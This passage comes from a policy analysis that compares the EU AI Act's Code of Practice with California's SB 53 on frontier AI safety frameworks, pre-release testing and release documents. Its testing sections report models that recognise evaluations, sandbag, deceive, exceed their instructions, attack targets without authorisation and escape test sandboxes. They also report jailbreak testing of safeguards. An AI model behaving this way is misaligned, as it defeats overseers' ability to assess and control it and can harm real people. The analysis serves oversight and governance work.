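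One yearly review can satisfy both laws if it follows the European method, but the record it produces could become evidence in California. The Code requires the company to record every instance in which it did not follow its framework, the reasons, and a plan to prevent a recurrence. Each instance may be a violation in California, where SB 53 has no exemption for failures that a company finds itself. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can demand documents in an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company should still keep the record, since it cannot correct failures it has not identified, but its lawyers will want to see it early.

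### How a promise becomes law in California

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces civil penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek. The state does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, or that the law required the developer to make the commitment it broke.

The statute separately prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly misreads its framework and releases a model without a promised safeguard may therefore be excused for saying that it complied, but the text contains no good-faith defence for the breach itself. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so honesty could still reduce it.

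A company can avoid breaching a commitment in its safety framework by changing the commitment first. SB 53 does not require advance notice or approval of a change, so on a literal reading a company could lower a safeguard one day, release a model the next, and publish the change and its justification up to 30 days later.

Signatories to the EU's Code also commit to implementing their frameworks, but their legal obligation is to meet Article 55. A company that fully implements a weak framework has probably complied with California's law, as long as the document addresses all ten subjects. It may still fall short in the EU, because the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework and Article 55 requires the company to actually mitigate the risks.

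### The frameworks companies use

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and finds that capability thresholds are a common element. Since SB 53 took effect, a company with an older policy has had to decide whether that policy should also be its legally binding framework.

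Anthropic uses separate documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matches safeguards to levels of capability. For SB 53, it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says meets the law's requirement to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic still uses the older policy and updated it in February 2026.

OpenAI also keeps its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, separate from its legal one. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary, for the EU, of a fuller Safety and Security Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

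Google DeepMind appears to rely on one main public document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), though a company may also give the AI Office a fuller version in confidence. The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, adds Tracked Capability Levels below them, where a risk is already significant enough to call for some assessment and mitigation. The result resembles the Code's system of tiers. The previous version had already introduced what Google DeepMind (2025) described as explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable, which the Code requires and SB 53 does not.

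Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks. According to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard starts from the second security level devised by the research institute RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. Those are the two kinds of attacker that signatories must plan for under the Code.

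Meta has published a single document, the Frontier AI Framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, compares company policies with the Code in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The version of Meta's framework in that comparison is 1.1, from July 2025. That version predates SB 53, which now requires Meta to review the framework every year. Meta has not signed the Code, so it does not have to give the AI Office a framework in the Code's form.

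Separate documents let a company limit its legal exposure. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not violated its SB 53 framework, because it has designated a different document as that framework. The argument would be weaker wherever the SB 53 document incorporates the Preparedness Framework. It also would not protect a company that kept telling the public it followed a policy it had abandoned, because SB 53 separately prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

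### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI became the first company to be publicly accused of breaking its own framework under the law. It had not yet published its separate legal document. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the company's approach to capabilities that create new risks of severe harm.

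Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. But in the system card, a report released with the model, OpenAI said it was treating the model as high although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated high until it has put safeguards in place against the risk. OpenAI had some safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, so the dispute was about whether the framework required others.

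*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group argued that a high cybersecurity rating also triggers safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added these safeguards before release.

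OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests or in the judgement of its internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

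Even if OpenAI reads its framework correctly, its position has a weakness because, by its own account, it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. It assumed the higher cybersecurity risk without definitive evidence, yet omitted the safeguards because long-range autonomy had not been demonstrated. The Code requires a safety margin to account for this kind of uncertainty. SB 53 does not, so in California the case would depend on what the Preparedness Framework promised.

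The timing of the clarification is also a problem for OpenAI. A company can narrow a promise in its framework by publishing an amended version with a justification. An explanation in a system card leaves the original text in force, and a court might not accept it as an amendment. OpenAI could answer that it only explained what the text had always meant.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not comment on whether it was investigating, and no finding or penalty over the release has become public. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but that suit is about a July cyberattack that models under test carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

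### The incentive to promise less

A company that fears such disputes has a reason to write a vaguer framework. If it promises that "two independent laboratories will test every model for biological risks before release", the state could prove a breach by showing that one test was missing. A promise such as "we consult outside experts where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 may therefore penalise a careful company for a small lapse while a less careful competitor that promised little remains compliant. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a related point to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

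The ten required subjects set a minimum. A framework without any thresholds would not comply, and failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation. But this excludes only the emptiest frameworks, because a company can describe how it "approaches" a subject in general terms.

Publicity puts some pressure on developers to commit to more in their frameworks. If a developer commits to little, the transparency report for each major release will contain little, and customers, journalists and competitors can see that. The pressure depends on how much they care, and most buyers of an AI model probably do not read its system card.

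Vague wording also does not reliably protect the company. OpenAI was accused over a passage it called ambiguous, and the ambiguity left room for the accusation. A narrow promise in exact terms is safer. The company would specify which capabilities trigger the safeguard, how it measures them, who decides in doubtful cases and what exceptions apply. This could reduce its exposure without weakening its safety practice.

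Other Californian laws may reach promises that a company leaves out of its SB 53 framework. In the November lawsuit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Its title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general, so it can cover a promise made in any document. The allegations remain unproven, but if the court accepts this theory, keeping promises in separate voluntary policies will protect companies less than they may expect.

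These replies reduce the incentive but do not remove it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. SB 53 was not necessarily the cause, since competition gives companies the same incentive.

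The Code makes it harder for companies to weaken their safety commitments than SB 53 does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, so they remain committed not to proceed while a systemic risk is unacceptable, whatever they remove from their voluntary policies. They can redefine acceptable risk, but they have to justify the change and show the AI Office the full text. Meta made no such commitment, so Article 55 itself sets its limit in the EU.

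## Testing a model before release

After a company defines acceptable risk in its safety framework, it must check whether a new model stays within that limit. Signatories of the Code follow a set sequence of steps before release, run tests that meet a detailed scientific standard and usually bring in outside evaluators. Under SB 53, the company chooses the method, the pass mark and the evaluator. A company under both laws can therefore design its tests for the Code and reuse them for SB 53 with small additions.

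### The assessment step by step

The European Commission's Code requires a full systemic risk assessment at least once before a model goes on the market. The table applies each step to the company from the earlier example. Its newest model solved 42 of 100 hacking tasks, below the second-tier threshold of 50.

| Step | What the signatory does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Lists the systemic risks the model could pose, always including the Code's four | Cyber offence is on the list automatically |
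| Build scenarios | Describes how each harm might come about | A criminal group uses the model to break into hospital networks |
| Gather background | Collects information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews | Past attacks on hospitals, and what rival models can already do |
| Evaluate | Tests the model's abilities, tendencies and effects | The 100 tasks, plus open-ended attempts by security experts |
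| Model the risk | Traces the path from the model's abilities to the harm | Experts work out which stages of an attack the model would make easier |
| Estimate | Judges the probability and severity of the harm | "Unlikely, with high impact" |
| Decide | Applies the framework's criteria, with a safety margin | A margin of 10 puts the model in the second tier, so first-tier safeguards are not enough |
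| Mitigate and reassess | Adds safeguards and repeats the assessment | The company filters requests, limits the riskiest functions to vetted users and tests again |

Companies exercise most of their judgement when they estimate the risk from test results. A score of 42 does not show how many hospitals criminals would attack or how much damage they would do. The Code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods for this step too, but they can express the estimate as a label such as "moderate" instead of a probability distribution. Two companies could run the same test, get the same score and reach different conclusions about the risk.

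A company's own risk categories may also omit risks that the Code covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not track harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks, so OpenAI, as a signatory, has to assess that risk separately.

The company can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still fits the model. The lighter tests it runs at trigger points during training do not have to meet the Code's standard for the full assessment.

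### What counts as a good test

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires every evaluation in the full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate in the test setting. It depends partly on the number of tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the 95% margin of error for a success rate p measured on n tasks is roughly:

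1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 42 successes in 100 tasks, the margin of sampling error is 9.7 percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 32% and 52%, a range that includes the 50% threshold. The company's 10-point safety margin would barely cover this error and would leave almost nothing for the other uncertainties it is supposed to cover. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the range narrows to between 37% and 47%.

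A test is also less accurate if the model saw the answers in training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI avoided this in a test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The model could not have memorised the results, though 21 is a small sample.

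A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. The Code suggests that companies document how the test environment differs from the real world. Turner describes another test of GPT-6.2, in which the outside evaluator Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The design avoids any danger, but it doesn't show how well the model would do with dangerous organisms and real equipment.

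Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found "barely any details" about one hallucination test in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, not even the number of test items. Omitting such details from a public document does not in itself breach the Code, because a signatory can demonstrate reproducibility by giving its data and code to the AI Office in confidence.

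Good tests must also draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. A model may score badly because testers gave it poor instructions, too little computing time or no tools. The Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the attackers in the risk scenario, and to give the model at least the tools it will probably have in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' practice with the Code, mentions weapons-related tests scored as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), if the attempts are independent. Real attackers can usually try again, so the higher figure is often more relevant.

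Safeguards that stop most attacks can still fail under repeated attempts. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks will give way at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The Code requires companies to test safeguards by attacking them, for example with prompts designed to get around a model's refusals (jailbreaking) or by retraining the model to remove those refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which automated attackers adjusted their strategy over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. In a separate, fixed set of attacks, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, to check that the model had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

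The Code also describes suitable evaluators, who might have a relevant doctorate or equivalent research experience, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. They need enough computing power and engineering help, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's internal signals and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, including test design and analysis of the results. Because this is only an example, a company that reuses an established test could argue for less time.

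### Where red-teaming is compulsory

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires adversarial testing even from providers that did not sign the Code. The Code's rule on evaluations lists red-teaming only as an example, along with benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A signatory could measure capabilities by those other methods, but it must still attack its own safeguards, to an extent that depends on how much its decision relies on them. The Code also mentions "frequent red-teaming" of the company's networks and buildings, which tests the company's security rather than the model.

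If a company concludes that a model is too weak to need any safeguards, the Code gives it little reason to red-team the model, but Article 55 still requires adversarial testing. The safest course is to do at least some of this testing on every systemic-risk model.

### Independent evaluators

Signatories must have independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

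A company may go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also waives outside evaluation for any risk on which the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

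- It raises no materially different risk scenario.
- It scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- It has no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A weaker model from the same family is the natural candidate for the exemption. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol below GPT-6.2 Astra for self-improvement and the same in cybersecurity and biology. These ratings would be too broad to justify the exemption, because the Code requires comparing benchmark scores. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because it is usually more capable than its predecessor. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find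 another or complete the work it skipped.

Outside testing takes planning. For example, a company without an established evaluator that wants to release a model on Monday, 1 March 2027 would have to open a public call for evaluators by 4 January. The call would run for 20 business days, until 29 January, and another 20 business days of testing would run from 1 to 26 February. This schedule ignores public holidays and contract negotiations, and leaves no time to fix any problems the evaluators find.

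SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before the model's release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and sent its final report on 13 November. The assessment took 15 business days, five fewer than the Code's example, though SecureBio already had a suite of benchmarks. It tested versions with full safeguards, a version without the separate filters that screen for biological content, and an unreleased version with no biological safeguards.

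On a test of practical virology knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra without filters scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio's most useful finding came from testing whether models would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with the filters off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

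The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have encountered the flaw. The flaw still mattered, because attackers can sometimes get past filters and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. The episode is good evidence for outside testing before release, when a developer can still change the model. But SecureBio measured the improvement on the same test that had exposed the flaw, so the result does not show that the model would refuse similar requests in other forms. SecureBio received the updated candidates on 6 November, which left it one working week before its final report.

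Outside tests can also miss things that a company's own staff find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, reported that in its own investigation Astra broke out of a browser's protections and combined several flaws to take control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", but anyone with only Irregular's results might have rated the model lower. This is a good reason for the Code's requirement that outside evaluation supplement internal testing rather than replace it.

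### What SB 53 requires instead

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer only to follow the approach in its own framework and to disclose its assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. It does not prescribe a test, pass mark or outside evaluator. A developer that used no third parties seems to meet the duty to disclose their involvement by truthfully saying so, unless it committed to using them in its framework.

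A California State Assembly committee amended an earlier version of the bill to require annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. They would only have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols, which is a narrower task than testing the model.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the omission. It quotes the California expert report's view that "transparency alone is insufficient" and warns that, without robust verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The criticism is persuasive when a company reports a reassuring result from a weak test. The Attorney General could sue if the report was misleading, but would first need to learn that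 the test was weak. The shortage of evaluators is a fair reason for caution, but the Code addresses the same shortage with an exemption and keeps the general rule. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and co-authors, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

A company that tests to the Code's standard will have more than enough to report in California, but it should adapt its cyberattack tests. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks covers only unsupervised attacks, so the company could run each task twice, once with an expert directing the model and once with the model working alone. The second set of scores would be directly relevant to California's definition of catastrophic risk.

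A developer should be careful about copying the Code's language into its Californian framework. If it promised evaluators "at least 20 business days", it would turn the Code's flexible example into a binding commitment. An assessment completed in 15 business days, as SecureBio's was, could then count as a violation in California even though the AI Office might accept it.

### Models that recognise tests

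All these tests rely on a model behaving as it would in use, but recent models often recognise that they are being tested. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes the evaluator Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning serious actions against the intentions of the model's developers or users. But the model often said that it might be in a test, which Apollo called "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". Apollo therefore doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

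The Code classes it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), and it requires testers to minimise that risk. Its suggestions include varying the test environment, inspecting the model's reasoning and measuring how well the model can evade oversight. The Code does not specify how much wider the safety margin should be when a model recognises that it is being tested, so each company has to decide this and justify its decision.

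A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it would do of its own accord than for tests of what it can do. Testers can often reveal a hidden ability by retraining the model on the task or giving it better tools. Retraining does not help them measure a tendency, because it may change that tendency. The problem is therefore most serious for loss of control, and less serious for biology and hacking, where much of the evidence concerns ability.

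Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence of a problem when the model recognises the test. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware of the simulation, but Robert Kirk of the institute still found its behaviour concerning because its reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had said were real. Good behaviour in such a test would be much weaker evidence, because the model might behave well only when it suspects that someone is watching.

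When researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform without being caught, it could do so, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Those tests show what the model can do when instructed, not what it does unprompted. To get closer to real conditions, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Realistic tasks are harder to recognise as tests, but OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also includes alignment evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo.

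More realistic tests can create their own risks, so a company that makes its tests more lifelike to keep a model from recognising them also needs to isolate them better. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the UK institute's paper on cyber tests it ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. In 122 attempts at two challenges, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the institute could not tell how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

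SB 53 has no rule on models recognising that they are being tested, but a developer could face a claim for making a misleading statement if it reported a clean result without disclosing that it knew the model had recognised the test. Reporting the weakness, as OpenAI did for Astra, is more informative and legally safer.

### Deciding whether to release

The Code bars signatories from proceeding with development, use or release when a model's risks are unacceptable, so keeping the model in-house is not enough to comply. SB 53 has no equivalent bar, so in California any limit on release comes from the company's own framework.

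Neither law bars a model's release solely because it has a high capability rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but released it in September 2026, after strengthening its safeguards against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself. Later that month, OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations,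 which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions.

The case illustrates how the two laws would apply, but it is not evidence that either worked, because OpenAI attributed the decision to its own safety standard. If these failures made the risk of losing control of the model unacceptable under OpenAI's criteria, the Code would have required the company to withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. OpenAI announced a similar plan. Jackson reports that the company intended to keep the same base model for future versions while working on the failings. If the risk had risen but remained acceptable, the Code would have permitted release, but the "similarly safe" exemption would have been hard to claim because OpenAI knew that the model's tendencies had become worse.

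In California, OpenAI could have released the model unless doing so broke its own framework. If it had, it would have had to summarise its risk assessments in a transparency report, but it shelved the model and so did not have to publish one. SB 53 therefore gives the public more information about models that companies consider safe enough to sell than about those that they hold back, although the models held back may be just as informative for policy.

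Jackson welcomes OpenAI's choice but argues that governments rather than developers should assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. A developer loses money and customers when it delays a model, and its competitors may be less cautious. A government would face the same weaknesses in the tests and would need expert staff to interpret the results, but it would not have the same financial interest in the decision.

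Neither law sets up a system for approving models before release. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning and require corrective measures, but the Code requires the company to hand over its full justification only when the model goes on the market.

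## Filing and publishing the release documents

A signatory of the Code that releases a model in both the EU and California has to write two documents about it. The Model Report goes to the AI Office in confidence and sets out the full case that the risks are acceptable. The transparency report goes on the company's website, and SB 53 only requires it to summarise what the company assessed and found. Most of the transparency report can come from the Model Report, but the deadlines differ, and the company may withhold different information from the AI Office than from the public.

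### What each document contains

The table compares Measures 7.1 to 7.7 of the European Commission's Code with section 22757.12(c) of SB 53.

| Subject | Model Report | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | Anyone |
| The model | Architecture, training method and data, versions, expected uses, the principles it should follow, topics it should refuse and its system prompt (standing instructions) | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions, the company's website and a means of contact |
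| Case for release | Detailed justification, safety margins, foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the company decided | None |
| Tests | All results relevant to understanding the risks, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results (large developers only) |
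| Outside evaluators | Their available reports and the reasons for choosing them, or an explanation of why there were none | How far they took part (large developers only) |
| Safeguards | All safety and security measures, including the limits of the safety measures | Other steps taken under the framework (large developers only) |
| Deadline | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of 15 business days | Before or at deployment |

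A company outside the Code gives the AI Office its own account of its measures instead of a Model Report.

The justification is the core of the Model Report. The company in the hacking example must defend its 10-point margin and show that its second-tier safeguards make the risk acceptable. It must also state what would invalidate this justification, such as the discovery of a reliable way around its request filters, and update the report if that happens.

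The random samples let the AI Office check a score without rerunning the test. A transcript may show that the model failed a task because of a software error, so the score understates its ability. But five samples could easily miss such errors. If they spoiled 10 of the 100 hacking tasks, five random transcripts would include at least one spoiled task only about 42% of the time, compared with about 90% for twenty transcripts. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must also hand over any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

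The required contents include an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and anything that materially changes the wider risks, such as an architecture that makes training much more efficient. SB 53 requires neither, and it sets no minimum level of detail for its summaries. The California Legislature said companies are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice.

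Both laws let developers avoid some duplicate paperwork. In the EU, a signatory may refer to documents it has already given the AI Office, and may cover several models in one report if the risk work on one can't be understood without the others. In California, a system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

### What the company may withhold

The AI Office receives nearly everything in a Model Report, because a signatory may redact the report only where a national security law that applies to the signatory requires it. An American developer that tested its model with classified material on nuclear weapons might have to omit those results, but it could not omit a training method merely to keep it from competitors. The AI Act's confidentiality rules, which bind the authorities that read the report, protect trade secrets. For outside evaluators' reports,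 the company must respect existing confidentiality agreements, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

For models released in both places, Europeans may learn more from the Californian report than from anything the Code requires. As with frameworks, a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to manage systemic risks. It does not have to publish one for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so the company presumably decides first.

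California's SB 53 makes publication the default but allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. For example, "We removed the filter's detection rules because attackers could use them to evade it" would probably be enough.

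This rule constrains frameworks more than transparency reports. A company has to publish its whole framework, so any deletion is visible. But a transparency report consists largely of summaries, and a company can omit details from those without redacting anything or giving a reason. Amendments to the bill also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

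### False and misleading statements

The main check on a flattering summary is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how that risk is managed and, for large developers, compliance with the framework. The ban covers statements in blog posts, interviews and sales presentations as well as the transparency report. Because its text is not limited to public statements, it might also cover the Model Report, although the Attorney General would first have to obtain a copy. The AI Act's confidentiality rules would probably not prevent that, since they bind the authorities, not the company.

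The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", an exception the legislature added by amendment. Suppose a company tests its model carefully and reports that the model gives no significant help with biological weapons, and a researcher later finds a prompt that unlocks such help. The exception should protect the original statement, but not if the company repeats it after learning of the prompt. It should also not protect an executive who makes the same claim without reading an evaluator's report that found the opposite, because the executive's belief, even if sincere, is not reasonable.

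A statement can also be literally true and still mislead. The company in the hacking example could tell Californians that its model scored 42, below the threshold of 50, while explaining in its Model Report for the same launch that it treated the score as 52 and moved the model to a higher tier. The public would then see only the reassuring part of the finding. The Attorney General could argue that the omission was material, and the Model Report would be strong evidence.

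The practical approach is to draft both documents from a single record of each test's model version, date, score, margin and conclusion. The documents can differ in length and in the risks they cover, but should not support different conclusions about the same test.

The California Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI similarly compares public assurances with internal events. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. The complaint's title page cites other statutes, so the case may not settle how courts read SB 53's ban, but it indicates the kind of evidence the state will look for.

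### A calendar for a launch on 1 June

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code plans to launch a model in the EU and California on Tuesday, 1 June 2027. On 1 February it approves a training run that will exceed both compute thresholds. It has already published its framework, but on 18 May it approves a material change because of early test results. The dates below are deadlines and ignore public holidays.

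| Date | AI Act and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Notify the Commission | Nothing to file |
| 15 March | Have a confirmed framework, four weeks after notifying | Nothing to file |
| 18 May | Confirm the framework at least two weeks before launch | Nothing to file |
| 25 May | Give the AI Office the revised framework | Nothing to file |
| 1 June | Provide the Model Report, or an interim one | Publish the transparency report |
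| 17 June | Nothing to file | Publish the revised framework and the reason for the change |
| 22 June | Provide the full Model Report, if delayed | Nothing to file |

Companies usually notify the Commission months before launch, so the four-week deadline normally falls first. The two-week deadline matters when a company notifies late, perhaps because additional training unexpectedly took a model past the threshold. The Code does not explicitly apply the two-week deadline to revisions of an existing framework, but a cautious company would meet it then too.

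The delay of 15 business days applies only to handing over the Model Report. The company must still complete its full risk assessment before launch, and its interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk picture. The extra time is available only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The delay is useful when outside evaluators finish only days before launch, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the AI Office may wait three weeks for the detailed results behind the company's conclusions while the public is already using the model.

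SB 53 has no such extension for the transparency report, so the company must publish its risk summaries on launch day, 1 June. However, it could wait until 17 June to publish the revised framework they are based on. Publishing both on 1 June would let readers check the summaries against the framework.

Early access can bring all these dates forward. If the company gave twenty business customers a preview on 18 May, for ordinary use rather than testing, the transparency report would be due that day. If some of those customers were in the EU, the model would probably be on the market there. The Model Report would then also be due on 18 May, and the framework deadline would move to 4 May.

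The company should arrange a secure way to deliver the Model Report well before launch. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a guide to submitting documents on systemic-risk models.

Later changes to a model can require new documents. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its original justification, for example by giving it powerful new tools, it must complete a new assessment and update the Model Report before the change reaches the market. The signatory must give the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Its most capable models generally need an updated report every six months, even without such a change. In California, a large developer's own framework determines whether the change calls for a new transparency report.

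### How far one system card goes

In September 2026, Anthropic released a model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both covers nearly all of California's list. It gives a date, a website, a support page for contact and the only type of output, text. It also describes who may use each version and links to a policy on prohibited uses. It gives less detail on languages, saying only in the introduction that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language. SB 53 requires "the languages supported", so a strict reader might expect a list.

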